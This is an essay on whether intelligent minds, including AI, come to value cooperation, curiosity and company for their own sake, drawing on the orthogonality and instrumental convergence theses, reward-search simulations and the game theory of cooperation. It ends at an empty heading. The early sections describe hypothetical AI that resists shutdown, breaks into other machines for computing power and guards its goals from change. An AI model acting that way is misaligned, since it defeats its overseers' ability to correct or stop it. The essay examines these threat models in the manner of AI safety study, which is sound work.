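# Whether intelligent beings converge on valuing cooperation, curiosity and social bonds for their own sake

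## The question, and the difference between wanting something as a means and as an end

Many animals cooperate, explore and live in company. Humans also value these things for their own sake. People study prime numbers with no use in mind, and they miss friends who could no longer do anything for them. Whether other intelligent beings would do the same is an open question in philosophy, evolutionary biology and the study of artificial intelligence. These values may be an accident of how one lineage of apes lived, or most minds may develop something like them, whether they come from natural selection or machine training. The answer matters to anyone who expects non-human minds, especially artificial ones, to hold most of the power someday. If such minds tend to care about knowledge, cooperation and company, a future they control might be partly good even if no one planned for it to be.

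Stories about humanity's successors usually make it easy to tell good successors from bad ones. Scott Alexander's blog post *Should The Future Be Human* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) gives a typical pair. In the happy story, machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments and make art that humans could not understand. In the unhappy one, a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of an AI with a single pointless goal, kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

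A harder case is a pair of machine civilizations that look alike from outside. Both have physics far more advanced than ours, and both consist of billions of agents that divide their labour, keep their agreements and settle disputes without fighting. In the first, the members want to know how the universe began, and they like working together. The second runs experiments and keeps agreements only because it has calculated that doing so yields more paperclips. A visitor could spend a year in each and see no difference. The difference would show once further research in physics had no practical use, because only the first would keep its laboratories open.

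In philosophers' terms, the members of the first civilization place *final value* on knowledge and cooperation, while those of the second place only *instrumental value* on them. A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants only because it helps to get something else. (Some writers say "terminal" instead of "final", as AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence* does.) Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of aeroplane passengers. They all have tickets because they wanted to be in another city, and most would gladly have skipped the purchase, but a careless observer might conclude that passengers enjoy buying tickets. An agent can also value the same thing in both ways, like a chemist who loves chemistry and also needs the salary.

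In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) treats words like "wanting" as metaphors when applied to machines. His argument relies only on the claim that a capable agent pursuing an objective will act as if it had reasons and fears, whatever goes on inside it. That reading is enough for most of what follows about behaviour and motive. It may not be enough for questions about worth, since many people would think a civilization that only acts as if it enjoyed discovery is a poor substitute for one that enjoys it.

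### Two theses about intelligence and goals

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), makes the standard case against expecting good values from intelligence alone. Its *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so a brilliant planner might care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular beach or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows a few extreme exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid will soon lose its intelligence.

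The argument that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is truly good and act on it depends on two disputed claims. One is *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants or believes. The other is that grasping those facts moves a mind to act. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if both claims hold, because an agent could be superb at planning but lack whatever other faculty it needs to understand the moral facts. Natural selection, training and strategy could also lead to shared values. Whether they do doesn't depend on moral realism, so researchers can investigate convergence before philosophers settle that debate.

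The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, which tells us little about how common each one is. A language could have a five-hundred-syllable word for "mother", but none does. Similarly, minds could be capable of having any goal and still cluster around a few, because the processes that produce minds are not random. Bostrom himself expects some clustering. He writes that an intelligent alien from a social species might well be loyal to its group and resent free-riders because of how it evolved, whereas an artificial mind need not care about such things at all. The thesis therefore contradicts the claim that intelligence guarantees good values, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that most minds of some kind acquire them.

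The second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Bostrom credits the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with the pioneering work. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) calls these shared means "drives", tendencies that will be present in an advanced AI unless something explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example, in the transcript of the accompanying conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that wants only to win at chess. It resists being switched off, because then it would win no more games. It tries to get more computing power, by breaking into other machines if need be, because that would help it win more games. It guards its goal against tampering, because a future version that preferred checkers would play less chess. The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess.

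Bostrom's version has five entries. Agents will tend to preserve themselves so they can keep working toward their goals, and to keep those goals unchanged, because a future self with different goals would work toward something else. They will want to think better so they can make better choices. They will also want more resources, and better technology to get more of what they want from those resources. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) groups much the same goals into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. His earlier *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) includes creativity as one of four drives. Arbital's list includes learning about the world and doing relevant scientific investigations.

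Inquiry is therefore on the list, but only when it helps the agent achieve its goals. Bostrom uses the standard measure, the *value of information*, which is the expected gain from making the best decision with the information rather than the best decision without it. By this measure, a fact that will never change any decision has no value. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. He also notes that the formal model assumes knowledge has no value for its own sake, so the model's results are not evidence that intelligent agents don't value knowledge in that way.

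The case for cooperation is weaker. In Omohundro's 2013 account, an agent that sees others holding resources has reason to take them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder, and trade has no priority over the rest. He concludes that builders should give such systems cooperative goals and surround them with laws, which would be odd advice if cooperative goals arose on their own. Arbital adds that a strategy is convergent only if it beats the alternatives, not just doing nothing. Paying $20,000 for a flight will get you to San Francisco, but you wouldn't do it if you could buy the same seat for $400. Likewise, trading with humans and respecting their property may bring a paperclip maximizer more paperclips than doing nothing would, but fewer than seizing everything. Bostrom points out that an agent that behaves well because good behaviour currently serves its goal will stop when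 the situation changes.

The strength of instrumental convergence is disputed. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the use of the thesis to argue that AI will seek power, and Salib disputes that AI will want to improve itself, a goal that appears on both lists. These doubts do little to help the optimist, because showing that all agents share fewer means would not show that they share any end.

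Arbital's entry contains a gap in the pessimist's case, though, because human curiosity is a separate drive. People wonder about things without first calculating how the answers will help them have descendants. Natural selection turned a useful means into something they want for itself. Arbital treats this as a special case, which arose because our ancestors learned by reinforcement for a very long time before any of them could plan. Bostrom describes another way a means could become an end, in which an agent that needs partners to trust it might deliberately adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify the change. Neither thesis answers the empirical question of how often means become ends, and in what kinds of mind.

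### Behaviour, motive and worth

Optimists often move from "intelligent beings cooperate and investigate" to "intelligent beings want to cooperate and investigate" to "a future run by intelligent beings will be good", as if these claims were equivalent. The forum post *Alien Axiology* makes both moves. Eyes have evolved independently many times because sight is useful almost everywhere. The post argues that social behaviour is useful in the same way, so intelligent species converge on cooperative values, and an advanced AI should too. Its main supporting argument is that a species that dominates weaker ones has no protection when a stronger one turns up, so restraint is prudent. Even if that is right, it gives an agent a reason to restrain itself only while it fears a stronger neighbour, and no reason to care about anyone. The conclusion about values therefore needs a separate argument, which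 the post doesn't give.

A machine can act as if it values something without valuing it for its own sake. A good chess program usually protects its pawns, but it has no attachment to them and will sacrifice one to force mate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this point in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They distinguish the act of investigating from the pleasure humans take in it and from the human habit of valuing knowledge as an end. They say optimists offer a false choice between delight in discovery and no interest in learning, when a mind could investigate constantly because it had learned from experience that investigation is useful. One reply to *A Semiotic Critique of the Orthogonality Thesis* makes the same objection about exploration and play. The objection is sound against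 inferring that a mind values these activities for their own sake because it engages in them. It does not show that future minds will be this calculating, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that today's language models might get some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did.

Whether beings value something for its own sake is also a separate question from whether they are good. They could be devoted to one another and show no pity to anyone else, or value knowledge so much that they would dissect a city's living inhabitants to get it.

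Once these claims are separate, the optimistic argument turns out to need five links:

1. Cooperative, inquisitive and sociable behaviour is common among intelligent beings.
2. In many of them it becomes a final value, so that they want to cooperate, find things out and keep company for the sake of it.
3. The *scope* of these values, meaning the set of beings to whom concern or cooperation extends, is wide enough to reach past kin and allies.
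4. The values last when their owners reflect on them, alter their own minds, and compete with rivals who lack them.
5. A future shaped by such values is worth something.

The links can fail separately. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out*, a short companion page to If Anyone Builds It, raises four objections. Three concern the step from a behaviour being useful to a mind valuing it for its own sake. Other minds may solve the same problems by other means, human kindness may owe a great deal to the details of tribal life, and machine training differs deeply from evolution. The fourth is that an AI that began with some kindness might not keep it as it grew cleverer and changed. None of the four concerns scope, although a mind could be very kind, but only to copies of itself.

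Some people who reject the argument agree with its supporters about what is valuable. In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky writes that he and like-minded researchers would be content with a strange galactic civilization of non-organic beings who enjoyed their lives in ways no human understood, but they expect a different outcome. He calls this a difference of prediction, not of values, so his disagreement is mostly about the first four links. Others dispute the fifth as well, including those who ask whether inquiry has any worth when a mind pursues it only as a means. Successionists, who think it acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, need every link to hold, or a substitute for any that fails.

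Because the links form a chain, moderate confidence in each justifies less confidence in the whole. Someone who gave each of the five links a 70% chance, and thought them independent, should give all five together about a one in six chance. The links are probably not independent, and most of them can hold partially. For example, a value can be partly final, or extend to some strangers and not others. So the outcome in question is a partly good future, which is easier to reach than a good one but harder to quantify.

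### Convergence and inheritance

A value is *convergent* when it arises independently in most minds of a given kind, whatever their origin. Bats and birds both have wings, but their last common ancestor had none, so the two cases are separate evidence that flight is worth evolving. Humans and chimpanzees both have fingernails because they inherited them from the same ancestor, so the two species are only one case of fingernails evolving. Similarity that comes from copying or descent is *inherited similarity*.

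Among the ways to predict what a superintelligent mind will want, Bostrom distinguishes asking which means would serve almost any goal from asking what the mind was copied from. A detailed emulation of a human brain might keep human motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Large language models are a looser case of copying, since they learn from enormous quantities of human writing. When such a model writes warmly about friendship or seems eager to understand a proof, that writing is an obvious source of the likeness, and would be even if no other mind in the universe cared about friendship or understanding. Similar behavior in many models trained on the same writing is therefore not independent evidence of convergence.

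Inherited similarity may still do a great deal of good if artificial minds learn curiosity and fellow-feeling from human books and keep them. But that benefit depends on what people choose to copy and how faithfully it is copied, so it gives no reason to expect decent values from a mind that came about some other way. Evidence for convergence has to come from minds with neither a human ancestor nor a human teacher, or at least from similarities that ancestry and teaching cannot explain. The available cases are animals whose intelligence evolved separately from human intelligence, populations in mathematical models and simulations, and learning machines that were never trained on human writing.

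## How selection turns a useful means into something wanted for itself

A squirrel that has never seen a winter will still bury nuts in autumn, and biologists explain this in two ways. The *proximate cause* is whatever in the squirrel makes it dig now, such as its response to shorter days. The *ultimate cause* is the reason that response spread. Squirrels that stored food left more offspring than squirrels that didn't. Both explanations are true, and the squirrel doesn't need to know the second.

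A final value can have a practical origin. Parental love evolved because it helped spread genes, but parents don't love their children in order to spread their genes, and adoptive parents love their children too. People often mistake the evolutionary cause of this love for a secret motive.

Selection works through wants because animals can't observe its results. *Learning and evolution* explains that selection's feedback is the number of offspring, while the animal gets a constant stream of sensations that indicate only very indirectly how well it is doing. An animal can't use its total number of offspring as a guide, because that total is complete only when it dies. Evolution can, however, turn some sensations into rewards, so that sweetness or warmth feels good and the animal seeks more of it. These wants helped the animal's ancestors reproduce, but they may not do so when conditions change.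 Humans still crave sugar, for example, though for many of them it now does more harm than good.

### Ends acquired within one life

Something similar can happen within one person's life. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, by the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), argued against theories that traced every adult motive back to a few instincts. Allport agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but he thought they then stop depending on them, as a grown tree no longer feeds on its seed. He called this "functional autonomy". In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. In another, a student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in the subject for life.

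Much of his evidence is anecdote, and some of it shows only that habits persist. He cites molluscs that keep to the rhythm of the tide for several days in a laboratory, but this doesn't show that they value the rhythm. He also concedes that a dog stops salivating at a bell if food never follows. Learned rewards often fade in this way, so practice alone doesn't reliably turn a means into an end. Wants that evolution builds in are more durable because they never depended on the animal's own experience of a payoff.

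Functional autonomy is also poor evidence for convergence. Allport thought adult motives were "infinitely varied", because they depend on what each person happened to do. Selection over many generations is more likely to produce shared ends, since it can act on means that were useful to nearly everyone.

### Searching for the best reward

Computer simulations make the evolutionary argument precise enough to test. In an early simulation, described in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether organisms could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Evolution shaped the standards by which the organisms judged their situation, and the organisms learned from those judgments. They found that populations that both evolved and learned were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one.

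Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the idea into a general framework with four parts:

1. A *fitness function* gives a score to a whole lifetime, for instance by counting the food eaten.
2. A set of candidate *reward functions* contains many possible rules for what the agent finds rewarding from moment to moment. At least one candidate simply copies fitness.
3. A learning agent receives one of these rules and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.
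4. A search tries each candidate in many sampled environments, averages the fitness scores, and keeps the candidate with the highest average.

The search is for the reward function r* = arg max E[F(h)], where r ranges over the candidate reward functions, h is the life history that an agent with reward r produces, F is fitness, and E is the average over environments and chance. Because the candidates include a rule that copies fitness, r* does at least as well as that rule. The question is whether another candidate does better.

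The reward function corresponds to the agent's final values, and what the agent learns about which places and actions lead to reward corresponds to its instrumental values. These agents are simple programs, so the comparison applies only to how their behaviour is organized, not to feelings.

In the first experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only food, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of 3,240 candidate rewards, every one that beat the best one that simply copied fitness penalized thirst, so the successful agents sought water for itself, although water added nothing to their fitness. The size of the penalty also mattered. The best was 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, and agents rewarded too strongly for not being thirsty didn't eat often enough.

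Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe the second experiment, which is closer to play, in more detail in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Two boxes stood in corners of the grid, and a closed box held food whenever food was available. The agent had to open a box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, agents lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so no behaviour could raise fitness during that half.

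The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. In both versions, the best one made opening a box attractive in itself. In the version with no food in the first half, a hungry agent received a reward of −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 if it had just opened a box. Agents with this reward spent the foodless period running between the boxes and opening them, so they already knew what to do when food arrived. Agents with the fitness-copying reward had to start learning then. Other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents neglected to eat.

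In this experiment, food came from boxes in every environment, and the evolved reward function captured that fact. The boxes' location varied between environments, so each agent had to learn it. A means is therefore a good candidate for becoming a final value if it was useful in most of the ancestors' environments and an individual would be slow to discover its use.

The best reward also depends on how long the agent lives. In the same research group's fish-or-bait experiment, a fish was worth 1 and a worm 0.04, but the agent could catch a fish only by carrying a worm from one corner of the grid to another without eating it. Learning this took about 12,000 steps. For shorter lifetimes, the best reward mildly favoured worms and ignored fish. For lifetimes of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it strongly favoured worms and punished eating fish, because the agent could learn to fish but would not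 live long enough to make up for what it lost while learning. From 26,000 steps, the best reward made fish highly rewarding and worms unpleasant. Agents whose reward kept the true ranking of fish above worms took up fishing only when they lived for about 40,000 steps.

So selection can make a creature prefer the opposite of what is good for it, if that preference leads to better results in the time available. Singh and colleagues also conclude that there is no sharp line between wanting food and wanting to play. Food and play are both rewarding because they tended to lead to reproduction, though play did so less directly. A taste for company or discovery is as real a value as hunger, even if its link to reproduction is more indirect.

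### Why limited foresight matters

An invented example shows why a creature would need such tastes. An agent lives for 100 steps. On each step it can either gather food, which brings one unit at once, or make a tool, which brings three units 20 steps later with no further work. The best plan is to make tools for the first 80 steps and gather food for the last 20, when a new tool would yield nothing before the agent dies. This plan yields 240 units from tools and 20 from gathering.

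An agent that looks only 5 steps ahead never foresees the benefit of making a tool. It compares one unit of food from gathering with none from toolmaking, so it gathers all its life. Evolution could add a reward for making a tool. The agent would weigh this reward against food, even though the reward doesn't feed it.

| Steps the agent looks ahead | Reward for making a tool | Food over its lifetime |
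|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 240 |
| 20 | none | 260 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 260 |
| 20 | 2 | 240 |

The short-sighted agent does far better once it likes making tools, which it then does for its own sake until it dies. The far-sighted agent already makes tools when they help it get food. A small reward for making them doesn't increase the food it gets, and a large one keeps it making useless tools through the last 20 steps of its life.

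*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes an experiment in which a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. From the worst starting point, it had to plan 8 steps ahead to see that a route led to food. The researchers varied how far it could plan, from 0 to 9 steps, and searched for the best reward function at each depth. Besides rewarding food, the candidate reward functions could reward actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place, which made it search systematically when no worm was within its planning range.

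With no planning, the bird moved at random and no reward could help it. When it planned 8 or more steps ahead, it already behaved optimally, so no added reward could help then either. In between, the added reward helped a great deal, and in some cases a bird with the reward did as well as one without it that planned two steps further.

On this account, final values lead a creature to do things that benefit it even when it can't work out the benefits. Cooperation and inquiry fit this description well, because they are useful in many environments and their benefits often come late, in emergencies or discoveries that nobody can predict. But a taste for status, revenge or hoarding could be useful in the same way, so the mechanism can explain why intelligent animals have final values without implying that those values are kind.

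The experiments were also limited, because the researchers chose reward features they expected to help and tested them in tiny grid worlds. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues later described the existing results as "weak mitigation" of limited computing power, meaning only that helpful rewards exist. The results don't show whether evolution would find such rewards in a richer world.

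### Whether more capable minds would need fewer final values

If final values make up for poor foresight, a mind with excellent foresight might need very few. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the true objective, and that extra rewards can help less as agents become less limited. Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument about people from Samuelson and Swinkels, who hold that someone who fully understood how the world works would leave more descendants by caring only about descendants than by also caring about food and sex. Someone without that understanding does better by caring about the intermediate things too.

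The mechanism that explains why humans value some things for their own sake seems to imply that smarter minds will have fewer such values. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that smarter minds will care more about curiosity and social bonds as ends in themselves.

But the prediction holds only if limited foresight is a mind's only constraint. Sorg and colleagues repeated the worm experiment with a bird that could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when standing on it. The bird also had no record of where it had just looked, and it kept expecting food where it had once found some. Singh and colleagues report that over 10,000 steps it ate about one worm on average when its reward copied fitness, and about 409 with the best reward, which again strongly favoured actions it had not taken recently. A bird that moved at random ate about 61, so without good information,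 unlimited planning did not help the bird whose reward copied fitness.

Better memory also reduced the need for an added reward. A bird that remembered where it had looked, and planned accordingly, ate about 0.115 worms a step with no added reward, while the forgetful bird ate about 0.075 even with the best added reward. So each improvement removes one reason for an extra final value, but real minds have many other limits. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* names three kinds of problem in which searching for a different reward might be particularly useful: varied environments, changing environments and short lifetimes. More intelligence wouldn't stop the world from changing, and a mind living among equally clever rivals has to predict them as their foresight improves along with its own. Some preferences are also useful because others can see them, and private foresight can't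 provide that benefit.

It seems likely, then, that a more capable mind would still have limits, but different ones, and that the values useful to it would change too. In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, a bird could not tell apart the two squares of a dark room between it and its food. The best reward made it dislike places that it predicted badly, and it learned to go the long way round. The forgetful bird had instead needed a taste for what it had not tried lately. Minds with different weaknesses could therefore end up with quite different final values, even if they all end up with some.

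History matters too, because human drives formed before our ancestors could plan, as Arbital points out about curiosity. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from If Anyone Builds It, extends the point to aliens. If they became good at mathematics before they formed large groups, they might base their alliances on calculated kinship or explicit agreements and never develop a feeling of fellowship that could extend to everyone. This is conjecture, but it fits the tool-making example, in which only the short-sighted agent gains from liking the work.

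It leaves open whether a lineage that later became far-sighted would lose the feelings it already had. In the example, a far-sighted agent loses 20 of 260 units of food because of its strong taste for tool-making, so selection would tend to weaken the taste over the generations. Once the reward fell below 1, the agent would no longer lose food, and selection would stop weakening the taste. The agent would still make tools for pleasure on days when there was no food to gather.

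## When cooperation evolves, and what the models leave out

Selection can build in a taste for cooperation only where cooperating tended to increase a creature's number of offspring, and there is a simple argument that it should never do so. Suppose one creature can give up c offspring to help another have b more, with b larger than c. If b is 3 and c is 1, two creatures that help each other gain 2 each, and two that refuse gain nothing. When only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and they call helping "cooperating" and refusing "defecting". Whatever the other creature does, a creature ends up with 1 more offspring if it defects, so two creatures that look after their own interests will both defect, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

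The creatures don't need to reason for this to happen. If they inherit a habit of cooperating or defecting and meet at random, defectors in any mixed population will have more offspring than cooperators, until no cooperators remain. The average payoff falls from 2 to 0, so selection leaves everyone worse off.

Biologists call the end point an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone follows it. Such a strategy must do better against itself than any alternative does against it. If an alternative does equally well, the strategy must do better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself. Defection is stable because a lone cooperator among defectors gets −1, while defectors get 0 from one another. Cooperation is not stable because a lone defector among cooperators gets 3, while cooperators get 2 from one another.

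### Five ways to make helping pay

Cooperation can still evolve if some mechanism directs the benefits of helping toward other helpers. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak describes five such mechanisms and gives the condition under which each allows cooperation to evolve.

The oldest explanation is kinship. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative can spread because the relative may carry a copy of it. Relatedness, r, is the chance that the relative shares the gene by descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If helping leaves the carrier with c fewer offspring on average and the relative with b more, the gene spreads when rb is greater than c. This is *Hamilton's rule*, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. J. B. S. Haldane anticipated it when he remarked that he would jump into a river to save two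 brothers or eight cousins.

Unrelated creatures can cooperate if they meet repeatedly, because each can make its help depend on how the other behaved. Suppose that helping gives the partner a benefit b and the helper loses c. Let w be the chance, after each meeting, that the same two will meet again, so that a relationship lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Cooperators help at first and then copy their partner's last move. Two cooperators each gain b − c in every round, while a defector gets b from a cooperator once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore does better than defecting if (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

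Reputation can also sustain cooperation among strangers. Suppose cooperators help anyone they don't know to be a defector, and q is the chance that they know a stranger's record. Among cooperators, a defector then gets b only when its record is unknown, or (1 − q)b on average, while a cooperator gets b − c. The cooperator does better if q > c/b.

In a network, creatures deal only with their k neighbours, and a cooperator helps all of them, losing c for each one, or kc in total. Offspring settle near their parents, so cooperators form clusters, and a cooperator has on average about one more cooperating neighbour than a defector. That neighbour's help is worth b, so cooperation spreads if b is greater than kc. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) derives this rule.

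Finally, a population may consist of competing groups whose cooperators help their fellow members. Defectors have more offspring than cooperators inside every mixed group. But groups of cooperators grow faster and split in two more often, and whenever one group splits, another dies out. Cooperation does best when the number of groups (m in the table) is large and the maximum group size (n) is small.

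| What directs help toward helpers | Condition | If b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | r > c/b | Helping a full sibling pays, but helping a half-sibling (r = 1/4) or cousin does not |
| Repeated meetings | w > c/b | The chance of meeting again must be more than 1/3 |
| Reputation | q > c/b | The chance of knowing a stranger's record must be more than 1/3 |
| Networks | b/c > k | Two neighbours each, as in a ring, is few enough, but four, as on a square grid, is too many |
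| Groups | b/c > 1 + n/m | The maximum group size must be less than twice the number of groups |

These thresholds depend heavily on how much the help benefits the recipient. If b were 10 instead of 3, selection would favor helping cousins and cooperating on the square grid. All five mechanisms involve some form of *assortment*, meaning that cooperators meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance. In reciprocity and reputation, cooperators may meet defectors just as often, but they stop helping them.

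The condition for repeated meetings requires relationships to last just one and a half rounds on average, but it ensures only that defectors can't invade a population of reciprocators. A lone reciprocator among defectors loses 1 to each new partner and never gets anything back. If w is 0.9, two reciprocators earn 20 from each other, and a defector earns 3 from a reciprocator. Reciprocators then do better than defectors only if they make up more than 1 in 18 of the population. So cooperation based on reciprocity may need another mechanism, such as kinship, to get started.

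### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Exploiting a cooperator earned 5 points, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1, and being exploited 0. Anatol Rapoport's program, *tit-for-tat*, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 entries. This time he didn't tell the players how long the matches would last, so they couldn't plan to defect at the end. Tit-for-tat won again.

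Axelrod thought tit for tat won because it was never the first to defect, punished defection at once, forgave opponents that returned to cooperating, and was easy to understand. It can't outscore its opponent in any single match, but it did well on average because it got other programs to cooperate.

Tit-for-tat's victory depended partly on the other entries. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the second tournament 25,000 times using the surviving code. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. Another 31% went to a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which could break out of cycles of retaliation and stopped cooperating with opponents that seemed to be playing at random. Many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat, and players cooperated on 75% of moves. When the researchers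 enlarged the field to 272 strategies, Borufsen's program did best of the original entries but came sixteenth. Most of the leaders had been tuned for the game by machine learning. They cooperated with strong opponents and took advantage of weak ones.

Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, found that tit-for-tat's success in Axelrod's tournaments also depended on the tournament design, the payoffs and the definition of winning. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarizes a study of 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments, in which winners tended to be nice and reciprocal, but also clever, adaptable and slightly envious. This supports a modest version of Axelrod's conclusion, in which reciprocity is a good policy among players who reciprocate, and a little opportunism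 often helps.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Axelrod's players never made mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern. However rare the accidents, in the long run the two players do no better than if they moved at random. With b = 3 and c = 1, they average 1 per move instead of 2. In the rerun of Axelrod's second tournament, a 1% chance of error on each move reduced cooperation from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program, then in tenth place, finished ahead of tit-for-tat.

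One remedy is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation, and it cooperates after a defection with probability 1 − c/b, or two times in three when b = 3 and c = 1. This is the most it can forgive without inviting exploitation. A partner that defects saves 1 now but loses 3 in the next round with probability one third, so on average it gains nothing.

*Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move if that move brought one of the two better payoffs and otherwise switches. After an accidental defection, the victim switches to defecting, and the player that made the mistake keeps defecting because it got 3. Both then get 0, so both switch, and cooperation resumes. A constant defector gets 3 against this strategy every other round, or 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2 per round that two players using the strategy each get. If b were less than twice c, constant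 defection would do better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a series of simulations in which strategies competed over many generations. In the first, by Nowak and Sigmund, players made occasional errors and could react only to the opponent's last move. Most populations ended up defecting permanently. But if something close to tit-for-tat was present at the start, it survived until the defectors had no one left to exploit, then spread, and later gave way to generous tit-for-tat. When players could also react to their own last move, 90% of runs reached steady cooperation after ten million generations, nearly always through strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift. In Linster's simulations, which had no errors in play, the most common survivor cooperated until its partner defected once, then never cooperated again. Cooperation was a frequent result across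 these simulations, but the strategies that sustained it differed widely in how readily they forgave a defection.

Cooperative strategies can also decline without any errors in play. *Game theory in biology*, a review of fifty years of research, points out that tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable. In a population of tit-for-tat players, those that always cooperate do exactly as well, so they can become common by chance. Defectors can then exploit them.

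### Extortion and the folk theorem

In 2012, Press and Dyson found strategies for the repeated game that depend only on the last round and yet force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, this overturned theorists' long-standing assumption that a player could not stay ahead of a sensible opponent.

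With b = 3 and c = 1, such a player can guarantee itself twice what its opponent gets. It cooperates with probability 0.8 after both have cooperated, 0.5 after it defected and the opponent cooperated, 0.3 after it cooperated and the opponent defected, and 0 after both have defected. If the opponent always defects, both end up with 0. If the opponent always cooperates, the opponent gets about 1.14 a round and the extortioner about 2.29. The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, even though the extortioner gets more.

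Extortion is much less successful in evolution. When two extortioners meet, each must get twice what the other gets, so both get 0. In a large population of extortioners, a creature that always cooperates gets 1.14 from each of them while they get nothing from one another, so it has more offspring. Extortion is therefore not an evolutionarily stable strategy. When Knight and colleagues added strategies of Press and Dyson's type to Axelrod's second tournament, those strategies were scattered through the rankings, and the overall winner was a generous strategy of that type.

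But this reply to Press and Dyson assumes that extortioners mostly meet other extortioners. An extortioner that always faces more accommodating players can keep its advantage. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played against computer programs. When matches were long and people knew that they were playing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and over half of the extortionate programs earned more than mutual cooperation would have brought. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes that victims defend themselves by refusing to give in, which can change the outcome. Refusing means earning less in the meantime, so it works best for someone who can wait.

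Even without extortionate strategies, repeated play allows very unequal arrangements. According to the *folk theorem*, if the players care enough about the future, any pattern of play can be a *Nash equilibrium* as long as it gives each of them more than they could secure on their own. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the example with b = 3 and c = 1, a player can always secure 0 by defecting.

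Suppose A and B adopt a rule that B always cooperates and A cooperates every other round. If either breaks the rule, both defect forever. Under the rule, A averages 2.5 a round and B averages 0.5. Permanent defection gives both nothing, so if w is above about 0.77, neither gains by breaking the rule. Equal cooperation and permanent defection can also be equilibria. The theory therefore can't predict that intelligent beings will converge on one moral code, or even on fairness.

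Evolution may still make some equilibria more likely than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bendor and Swistak proved that strategies supporting any amount of cooperation, from none to complete, can be stable in a weaker sense than the usual one. They also showed that when future meetings are very likely, strategies that never defect first and always retaliate can withstand invading groups of nearly half the population, which is the most any strategy can withstand. This is some reason to expect cooperation more often than the folk theorem alone would suggest, but the proof assumes that nobody makes mistakes.

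### What the results depend on

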